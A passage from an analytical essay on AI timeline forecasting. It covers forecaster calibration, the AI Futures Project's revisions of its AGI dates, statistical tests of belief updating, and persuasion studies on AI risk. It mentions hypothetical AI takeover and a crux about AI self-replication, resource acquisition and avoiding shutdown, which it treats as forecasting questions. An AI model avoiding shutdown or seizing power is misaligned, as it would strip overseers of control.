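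Todd's record shows how the two kinds of evidence can point in different directions. Of his five forecasts for LEAP, he counts three results within his range and two far above it. LEAP's ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile and should contain half of all results, so three out of five is about what a calibrated forecaster would expect. Both misses were in the same direction, however. (The count is provisional, since it includes forecasts for the end of 2026. Todd also says he forecast 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but LEAP's dates were 2025, 2027 and 2030. If he meant 2025, that forecast was fairly close.)

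A reliable test needs many more questions. If only 35% of results fell within a forecaster's 50% ranges, it would take about 45 independent questions to make chance an unlikely explanation. The XPT has 38 resolved questions, but their outcomes share causes, and many were about rare events that didn't happen, which most people get right. LEAP is the most promising of these projects because it collects ranges from the same people every month on subjects as different as electricity use, drug sales and self-driving cars. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments with questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months, which would build a record faster.

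### Starting from an outdated figure

Forecasters often start with the latest known value and add the growth they expect. If that value is out of date, the forecast can be wrong even when they estimate the growth correctly.

The clearest case of an outdated forecast comes from the first stage of the XPT in 2022. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, when Minerva had just reached 50%. Steinhardt attributes this to their missing the Minerva result, possibly because they had run out of time. They raised their forecasts considerably in the second stage. Part of the experts' early advantage may therefore have come from knowing about Minerva rather than from better judgment.

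Organisers can also give forecasters an outdated figure. The AI Digest survey gave $4.7 billion as the three companies' starting revenue, but the OpenAI part of that was from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion if applied to Epoch AI's figure. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and the result. The rest arose because revenue grew by a factor of 4.8, faster than the median forecast implied.

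In another case, correcting the baseline reverses the verdict. LEAP asked what share of US working hours people would spend with help from generative AI, and told panelists that the share in September 2024 was 2%. According to Todd, most expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%, so they seem to have been too cautious. But the researchers behind the 2% later revised their work, and the middle of their new range for November 2024 is 4.1%. If that figure is right, use grew by about 40% when the panelists had expected it to double. They expected adoption to spread too fast and ended up with a forecast that was too low. (The new range runs from 1.6% to 6.6%, so the true growth is very uncertain.)

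LEAP's panelists saw a best FrontierMath score of 19%, from April 2025, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 31%. That forecast soon looked too cautious, because another model scored 29% in August. But the panelists had already answered by then, so their forecast wasn't out of date when they made it.

Outdated baselines don't always lead to low forecasts. People who took the AI Digest survey early saw a best SWE-bench Verified score of 55%, which OpenAI's o3 soon raised to 71.7%, but the median forecast was still too high.

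### Where forecasters expected too much

The forecasters who predicted too high a score on SWE-bench had good arguments. They pointed out that coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies were working hard on this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start climbing. Epoch AI agrees with all three points and isn't sure why the score stopped at about 81%. Together, different models had solved 87% of the problems, so the benchmark itself was probably not the obstacle.

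They also overestimated public concern. The share of Americans naming technology as the country's main problem had been about 0.4%, so a forecast of 2% meant a fivefold rise, and the actual rise was about half that. Some who expected a much larger increase thought job losses and safety fears would alarm people during 2025. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues more generally that well-known AI forecasters have a better record on capabilities than on politics, the economy and culture. Economic forecasts can also be too low, though. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

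Capabilities have sometimes fallen short of forecasts too. In Steinhardt's contest, scores on a test of whether image recognition systems can withstand deliberately altered pictures rose more slowly than expected. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

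Outside AI, the XPT participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The experts may have done better on AI because they know the field better, or because they tend to expect their own fields to advance quickly. The AI results alone can't separate these explanations. The climate results count against the idea that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

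In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups were much more accurate than educated members of the public.

### Simple rules and the long run

Individual XPT participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which made the rules hard to beat, though predicting no change would have been very inaccurate on the MATH benchmark. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat the trend rule.

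A similar rule would have improved forecasts for FrontierMath in 2025. One LEAP panelist noted that the best score had been rising by about five percentage points every couple of months. Continuing that trend from 19% in April gives about 40% at the end of the year, which is almost exactly the true result and nine points above the experts' median. The panelist slightly overestimated the rate, but the actual average rise between June 2024 and August 2025 would have given about 36%, still closer than the median. A straight line is a good check on forecasts that assume a slowdown, but it fails when progress speeds up, and neither version would have predicted 94% by September 2026.

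So far, accuracy on short-range questions has not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust. In the XPT, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. Those estimates are not timelines, and 38 questions may be too few to identify the best forecasters, so a link could still emerge. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

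## When forecasters revise in public: learning or over-reaction

A few forecasters publish dated timelines, revise them openly and explain each change. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has an unusually detailed record of doing so. The group moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in all three of its 2026 updates. It may have learned from new evidence each time, or given too much weight to the most recent events. Statistical tests can help separate these explanations, but they require far more revisions than the group has published.

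### Why the scenario takes place in 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the scenario's pace was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication in April 2025, that median had moved to 2028. Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the scenario in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Some of the other authors had medians in the early 2030s.

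The mode of a timeline forecast usually comes before the median, because the probability of later arrival is spread over many years. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the median is late 2029, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%. A reporter who compared the mode with the median would announce a delay of more than two years, even though the forecast hadn't changed.

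Several newspapers made this kind of comparison in January 2026. Antena 3's Romanian report *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays the Guardian's story, says Kokotajlo's team moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s. The report does mention that 2027 was only the "most likely" date.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles had compared an old modal forecast with a new model's output. Some articles had also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's settings. The output was not a median either, because it came from a single run with every setting at its median value. For example, if AGI needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a median arrival time of five years, such a run gives five years, but the chance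 of having both by then is 25%.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. If a year given without a month means the middle of that year, these are delays of about two and a half and three and a half years. The authors concede that they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently.

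### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The authors' forecasts cover several milestones.

- An automated coder is AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- AGI, in these forecasts, means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

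| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 (Lifland), August 2025 (Kokotajlo) | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
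| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Before November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Kokotajlo gave his August 2025 date after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt had just moved his own dates later. According to Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring unusually fast progress, but it hadn't. That is a sound reason to move his dates later. He gave less weight to an argument for raising the chance of automated AI research by 2033, which was that the METR trend had become safer to extrapolate.

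In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast two years later, partly because he and his colleagues had corrected errors in their model, several of which titotal had pointed out. In December the group replaced that model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the new one, puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. A year later, the size of that early speedup badly surprised the group.

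In April 2026 they reversed direction. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave four main reasons:

1. METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements.
2. The group had added results for new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Both authors now thought that time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland's to 4.5.
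4. Kokotajlo lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The list may double-count Opus 4.6, which appears in the new data, helps to justify the faster doubling time and is the stated reason for the lower requirement. On a plain exponential trend, cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. His median moved by roughly a year and a half, so the lower requirement could account for a substantial part of the change. The lower requirement may still be justified, since a model can be more useful in practice than its measured time horizon implies, but it rests on one person's impression of one model.

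### The ranges behind the August dates

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their timelines as only slightly shorter than in April. They also published the years by which each of them gave an automated coder a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving.

| Author | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
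| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's 80% range spans a little over three years and Lifland's spans more than 43, although their medians are only about two years apart. If nobody has an automated coder by mid-2030, the arrival date will fall outside Kokotajlo's range, but it could still fall within Lifland's at any point in the following four decades.

Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he widened his range by lowering the figures to 60% and 80%.

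Kokotajlo became slightly more confident instead, because three methods of estimating when the automated coder will arrive had given him nearly the same date. One extrapolates time horizons, another extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, and the third uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The result of the uplift method depends heavily on its inputs. In a simple version, Kokotajlo put the present speed-up at 2x and the speed-up at full automation at 20x, and assumed that the part above 1 doubles every five months. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

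Surveys of Anthropic's staff implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after an adjustment for one unusually strong model. With that figure, the same calculation gives November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all of them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges in a footnote that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs.

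### One report and a large revision

The biggest revision came in November 2026, less than three months later. METR had spent several months inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

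Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, the chance of an effect this large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three. All the authors now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

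They checked the new date in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their model in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026, and the median of those runs was February 2027. When they also required the runs to match an estimate for May 2026, they got a later date.

A result that a forecaster thought 4% likely should cause a large revision, but the size depends on how much they trust the measurement. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of publishing an estimate like this if the true effect was 1.7 or more, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Bayes' rule would then raise the 4% to only 20%. Reaching 70% would require the estimate to be 56 times as likely if the true effect was 1.7 or more than if it was smaller. The authors had other evidence and had never fully trusted their model, so their starting probability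 may have been well above 4%. Still, anyone who keeps only the runs that match an estimate is treating that estimate as true.

Critics disagree about whether the forecasters revised too much or too little. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many of these revisions came months late. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for its Opus 5.5 model, and company staff had been saying for months that progress was accelerating. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. If Mowshowitz is right, the August forecasts were partly out of date.

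Naam, who doubts that benchmark trends reflect real work, points out that between June and October 2026 the length of task AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the scenario or the METR trend implied. He thinks the gap is widening. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which explains why Greenblatt now expects faster progress, also reports shorter time horizons on companies' internal tasks than on METR's, but only by a factor of two or three, and with no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. The two sources use different data, and outsiders can't settle the question from METR's report because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

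### Dates that don't measure the same thing

These dates moved partly because the authors changed what they were forecasting. The "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027* was a somewhat more demanding milestone than the automated coder that replaced it. A superhuman AI researcher must do more than either, so the move from an automated coder in November 2027 to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a larger revision than the years alone suggest.

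The forecasts' assumptions also changed. Until August 2026, the group's documentation implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and other deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. Since then, all of them have given dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This change would make the date earlier for an author who had allowed for slowdowns, even if that author had learned nothing new about AI.

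A condition like this could also excuse a failed forecast. If no superhuman AI researcher exists by the end of 2027, the forecasters could blame a deliberate slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a rule making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research would delay the milestone by about two months. He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would hold back dangerous capabilities by two or three days. By the forecasters' own estimates, then, such measures could explain a miss of a few weeks or months but not one of several years.

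The older dates are even less comparable. The group lists Kokotajlo's AGI median as 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, but it inferred both from the probability he gave for a single year, 2040. The 2030 date it lists for November 2020 was his median for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. His forecast had clearly moved much earlier, but the exact size of the shift is unknown.

### Many forecasters moving together

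*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?*, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares the AI Futures authors with other people who publish AGI dates. It charts 13 named forecasters, the Metaculus crowd and the company's own forecast. Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, several, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, changed to later dates, and only Todd changed to an earlier one. Between January and April 2026, everyone who revised their date moved it earlier.

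The chart's author rounded the forecasts to four dates and admits that calling some of the definitions similar is "a bit of a stretch". The chart also includes only people who publish precise forecasts and revise them, which leaves out most well-known people in AI. The unanimous movement in 2026 therefore describes only people who chose to revise.

Forecasters who see the same news should often move in the same direction, even if they never speak to one another. Herding means moving towards other people's dates without enough independent reason. The AI Futures forecasters' explanations show some signs of herding. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo's later date in August 2025 followed Greenblatt's. In April 2026 the group gave some weight to company researchers who kept saying that automated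 AI research was close.

Deferring to well-informed people can be sensible, since they may know something the forecaster doesn't. But readers can then mistake the resulting forecasts for separate evidence. If Greenblatt moves his forecast later because of a slow year, and Kokotajlo moves his later partly because Greenblatt did, both revisions reflect the same slow year. The same applies to everyone who revised after METR's report. If its central estimate proves too high, many of them will have to reverse their revisions at the same time.

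Kokotajlo and Lifland have not simply copied each other, however. Their medians for an automated coder stayed about two years apart in January, April and August 2026. When a reader pointed out that their AGI forecasts weren't converging either, Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". A persistent gap between close colleagues is hard to explain if they share all their evidence, but herding would have narrowed it.

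Other people's revisions also don't show who was right, because they are still forecasts, not results. FutureSearch's forecasters had studied the *AI 2027* model before publication and expected a superhuman coder later than its authors did, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. When the authors moved their forecast later during 2025, Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch took this as light evidence that his team's disagreement had been in the right direction. FutureSearch reported that within months Kokotajlo and Lifland had "snapped back" toward earlier dates.

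### Can one revision predict the next?

A forecaster who expects the next revision to be towards an earlier date should make part of that revision now. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), the economist William Nordhaus turned this principle into a test of whether past revisions to forecasts of the same event help to predict later ones. Repeated revisions in the same direction suggest under-reaction, while reversals suggest over-reaction. Nordhaus found that revisions to the forecasts he studied tended to continue in the same direction.

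Kokotajlo revised his forecast seven times from February 2025 to November 2026, moving it later four times in a row and then earlier three times in a row. On this test, the long runs suggest slow reaction, if anything, although the reversal looks like over-reaction. The pattern is weak evidence of either, because if the direction of each revision were a coin toss, seven revisions would contain at most one change of direction about 11% of the time (14 of the 128 possible sequences).

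Published medians are also the wrong numbers for this test. Revisions to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2030, should average zero, but a median date tends to slip later as years pass without AGI. That slippage explains only part of Kokotajlo's run of later dates. His median was about 3.2 years away in April 2025 and would have stayed that far away under a constant yearly chance of AGI, but by January 2026 it was 4.9 years away.

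Lifland's earlier record is better evidence of slow reaction because it runs against this drift. His AGI median moved earlier five times in a row, from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought the AI safety field attracted people who favoured them. In 2022 he wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had "badly underestimated" progress on the MATH and MMLU tests, and moved his median to 2050. He no longer remembers exactly why he made the next two revisions. He may have given up the discount too gradually, or AI may have kept surprising him, and five revisions are too few to tell which.

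### Comparing movement with uncertainty

Another test compares how much a forecast moves in total with how much the forecaster's uncertainty falls. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecaster's probability. This is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule with sound starting beliefs, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

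The proof takes one line of algebra. If a forecaster moves from *p* to *q*, then

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. The right side is zero on average because *p* is already known and a good forecaster's next probability *q* equals *p* on average.

Over-reaction breaks the equality. The forecaster who began with a 20% probability on the fast trend should have moved to 43% after a strong result. If they jump to 80% instead, they have moved by 0.6, which squares to 0.36, but their uncertainty has not fallen, because 0.2 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2 are both 0.16. One such jump does not prove over-reaction, since the equality holds only on average, but a forecaster who made many would show far too much movement for the fall in their uncertainty.

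A forecaster can ignore all news and still pass the test. Suppose someone gives 10% to each of many events, never looks at the news, and turns out to be calibrated. Each forecast stays at 10% until the outcome is known. One time in ten it then jumps to 100%, which adds 0.81 of movement, and nine times in ten it drops to zero, which adds 0.01. The expected movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. Uncertainty falls from 0.1 × 0.9, also 0.09, to zero, so expected movement equals the reduction in uncertainty, as the test requires.

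If the same forecaster swings from 10% to 20% and back before the question resolves, the swing adds 0.02 of movement (two changes of 0.1, each squared) and no reduction in uncertainty. Someone who did this on every question would have 0.11 of expected movement against 0.09 of reduction, an excess of 22%. A single swing can be reasonable, for instance if a promising result turns out to be a mistake. Accuracy scores are needed to distinguish the two forecasters from someone who follows the news well, whose forecasts should get closer to the right answers before the questions resolve.

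Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. People who moved a lot on one question also tended to move a lot on others. The result counts against assuming that forecasters always react too little, although these forecasters were not AI experts.

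Some of any excess movement can come from noise in people's answers. In the comments on Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update, one reader compared his views with theirs, then rechecked his numbers, corrected himself and added, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". Changes like this add movement without reducing uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin suggest treating large random errors as a fault the test should detect, since a careful forecaster would not make them.

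### Small steps, weak news and strong news

In *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020), Pavel Atanasov and colleagues studied how forecasters' revision habits relate to accuracy, using more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, while less accurate ones tended to repeat their first answer or to make rare, large changes.

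People who revised in small steps did better because their first forecasts were better and needed less correction, so making smaller revisions wouldn't necessarily make a forecaster accurate. Small steps can also mean that someone is reacting too slowly, spreading over five revisions a change that one piece of news justified at once. By this standard the AI Futures Project's roughly quarterly updates are a good habit, but the jump of November 2026 is less reassuring. It was either a large correction that the authors should have made in stages or a response to exceptional news.

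Whether forecasters over-react may depend more on the strength of the news than on their character. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters do the same, they would shift their dates too far after a disappointing product launch and not far enough after a real change in the pace of progress. The same people could then have over-reacted in 2025 and been slow to respond to acceleration in 2026. Nobody has yet tested this on AI timelines.

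### How many revisions a verdict would need

A single series of forecasts must move a lot before it fails the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for a forecast that starts at 50%, a total movement above 2.69 would reject good updating with 95% confidence, though they suspect the true threshold is nearer 1.31. A change of 20 percentage points adds only 0.04 to the total, so a forecaster would need 68 such changes to pass 2.69, or 33 to pass 1.31. Kokotajlo has made seven revisions since the start of 2025.

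The test has no threshold for too little movement. A single series of very small changes can never fail it, because a good forecaster may have received little useful evidence. The test therefore cannot show that an expert who has barely changed a 5% forecast for ten years is under-reacting, however much news they have ignored. It also cannot show this for an expert who publishes only an expected date, because nobody can tell whether a five-year change is large or small without knowing how widely the forecaster's probability is spread.

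Combining many forecasters would help if they had published probabilities for the same events. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the dataset, which means 75 changes of 20 percentage points. FutureSearch's chart has 15 forecasts at four dates, so it contains at most 45 changes, and those are changes in predicted dates for loosely matched milestones. The forecasters were also responding to the same few events, so their changes provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

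## Why months of argument changed few minds

Experts who publicly revise their timelines are mostly responding to news about AI, but they could also change their minds after being shown an argument or a fact they had overlooked. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tried to change minds this way, in its 2022 tournament, XPT, and in a smaller project in 2023. In both, people with opposing views argued for weeks or months and mostly ended close to where they began. This is only indirect evidence about timelines, because the published before-and-after figures are estimates of how dangerous AI is, not when it will arrive.

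### Four stages of persuasion

Participants in the tournament went through four stages.

1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise after discussion.
3. The organisers combined these teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other before revising again.
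4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and had a last chance to update.

The institute paid cash prizes to participants whose teammates found their comments and explanations most useful. It also set money aside for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030. A bonus for being right about 2100 would not motivate participants, so on the long-range questions they also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and earned rewards for coming close.

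*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with the institute's research director, gives the tournament's forecasts of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts went from 6% to 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%, slightly further from the experts' original estimate. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the experts' drop, which may have come from the news at the time, and he calls persuasion in the tournament "largely a wash".

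Some of the exchanges he read made no progress. An expert would base a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster would answer that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Others went better, usually when one person pointed out a specific fact the other had forgotten.

The two groups' timelines also differed at the end. Rose Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives their final forecasts for when a single AI system could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097. Each median lies well inside the other group's range, so neither group thought the other's date unreasonable. One team attributed its own disagreement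 to "projecting from very recent trends compared to taking the long view". Its members with short timelines were extrapolating from the latest models, while the others had in mind 75 years of optimistic predictions.

Discussion didn't make the forecasts consistent across questions either. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The later survey used a stricter definition of AGI, AI that could fully and cheaply replace human labor or transform the world as profoundly, and more than twice as many superforecasters answered it. Even so, it is odd that the chance was lower for a deadline 20 years later.

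### Eight weeks with the other side

Some critics of the tournament thought its participants had covered too many subjects to engage properly with any of them. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI alone, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics from XPT participants who had given very low estimates of the risk from AI. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. It also recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community, a movement concerned with doing the most good.

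For eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts, argued online and met on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute reports each group's median estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
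| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

These figures measure risk, not timelines. A participant who expected AI to be safe whenever it came could have moved their AGI date from 2070 to 2035 without changing their risk estimate.

The five-point fall in the concerned group is poor evidence of persuasion. Six of its 11 members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said this was because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. A few such changes can easily shift the median of such a small group. The sceptics' rise was too small to be statistically significant.

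Catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The groups were also far apart on a less extreme outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The median concerned participant gave that a 32% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

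### Close on powerful AI, four centuries apart on its dominance

The two groups nearly agreed on how likely very capable AI was to arrive this century. The institute asked for the chance that, by 2100, someone would develop AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The median sceptic said 90%, and the median concerned participant said 88%.

People can agree on that 90% and still have very different timelines. If a forecaster in 2023 thought the chance was the same every year, 90% by 2100 would imply a median of about 2046. Someone who expected almost nothing before 2070 and rapid progress afterwards could also give 90% but have a median in the 2080s.

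The groups disagreed sharply about the longer run. Participants estimated when, if ever, they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The typical sceptic therefore seemed to expect powerful AI within 77 years, but no AI takeover until at least 350 years after that.

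Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have severe effects, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of coordinated decisions or prohibitive costs, compared with 4% in the concerned group. These reasons resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI's effects will lag far behind its capabilities. They don't obviously account for a delay of three and a half centuries, which the institute says it still wants to explain.

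Some of the difference may come from how the question was worded. A reader asked in the comments whether displacement included a future in which people choose to follow AI advisers who serve them well, or one in which they gradually merge with machines. The institute acknowledged that the wording allowed for the first and was unclear about the second. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts such disputes into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Participants who imagined different kinds of displacement would have had a definitional disagreement, which clearer wording could remove.

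The groups' forecasts were also closer when the institute extended the period to 1,000 years and added other bad outcomes, such as AI halving the population or making most people's lives miserable. The concerned group then gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes, and the sceptics gave 30%. The longer period doesn't explain all of the convergence, since the list of outcomes grew as well, but part of the apparent disagreement about how dangerous AI is was about when the harm would come.

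### What a crux is worth

The participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes about the risk from AI. They considered about 40, most of which would resolve by 2030. For each one, they gave the probability of the event and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened and if it didn't.

In the institute's example, a concerned participant begins with a 25% risk of catastrophe. They think there is a 20% chance of an event that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the original figure, as they should for any good forecaster:

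0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The institute compares a crux with an oracle that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, gives results that fit its figures. For a probability *p*, entropy is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

A forecaster's uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 when their probability *p* is 50% and zero when *p* is 0% or 100%. At 25% it is 0.811. Learning the answer to the crux would change it to 0.335 with 20% probability or 0.878 with 80% probability, which averages 0.769. The crux is therefore expected to remove 0.042, about 5% of the 0.811 that the oracle would remove. For a sceptic who starts at 1%, and would move to 3.37% if an event with a 20% chance happened or 0.41% if it didn't, the figure is about 9%. At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was 5% to 10% as informative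 as the oracle.

A question can be informative to one person and still do little to narrow a disagreement between two. The question expected to narrow it most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics gave this a chance of about 1%, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If years passed without such a finding, the concerned group would worry less. The institute calculated that, for a typical pair, learning the answer would reduce the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

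An invented pair of forecasters shows why the expected reduction is usually small.

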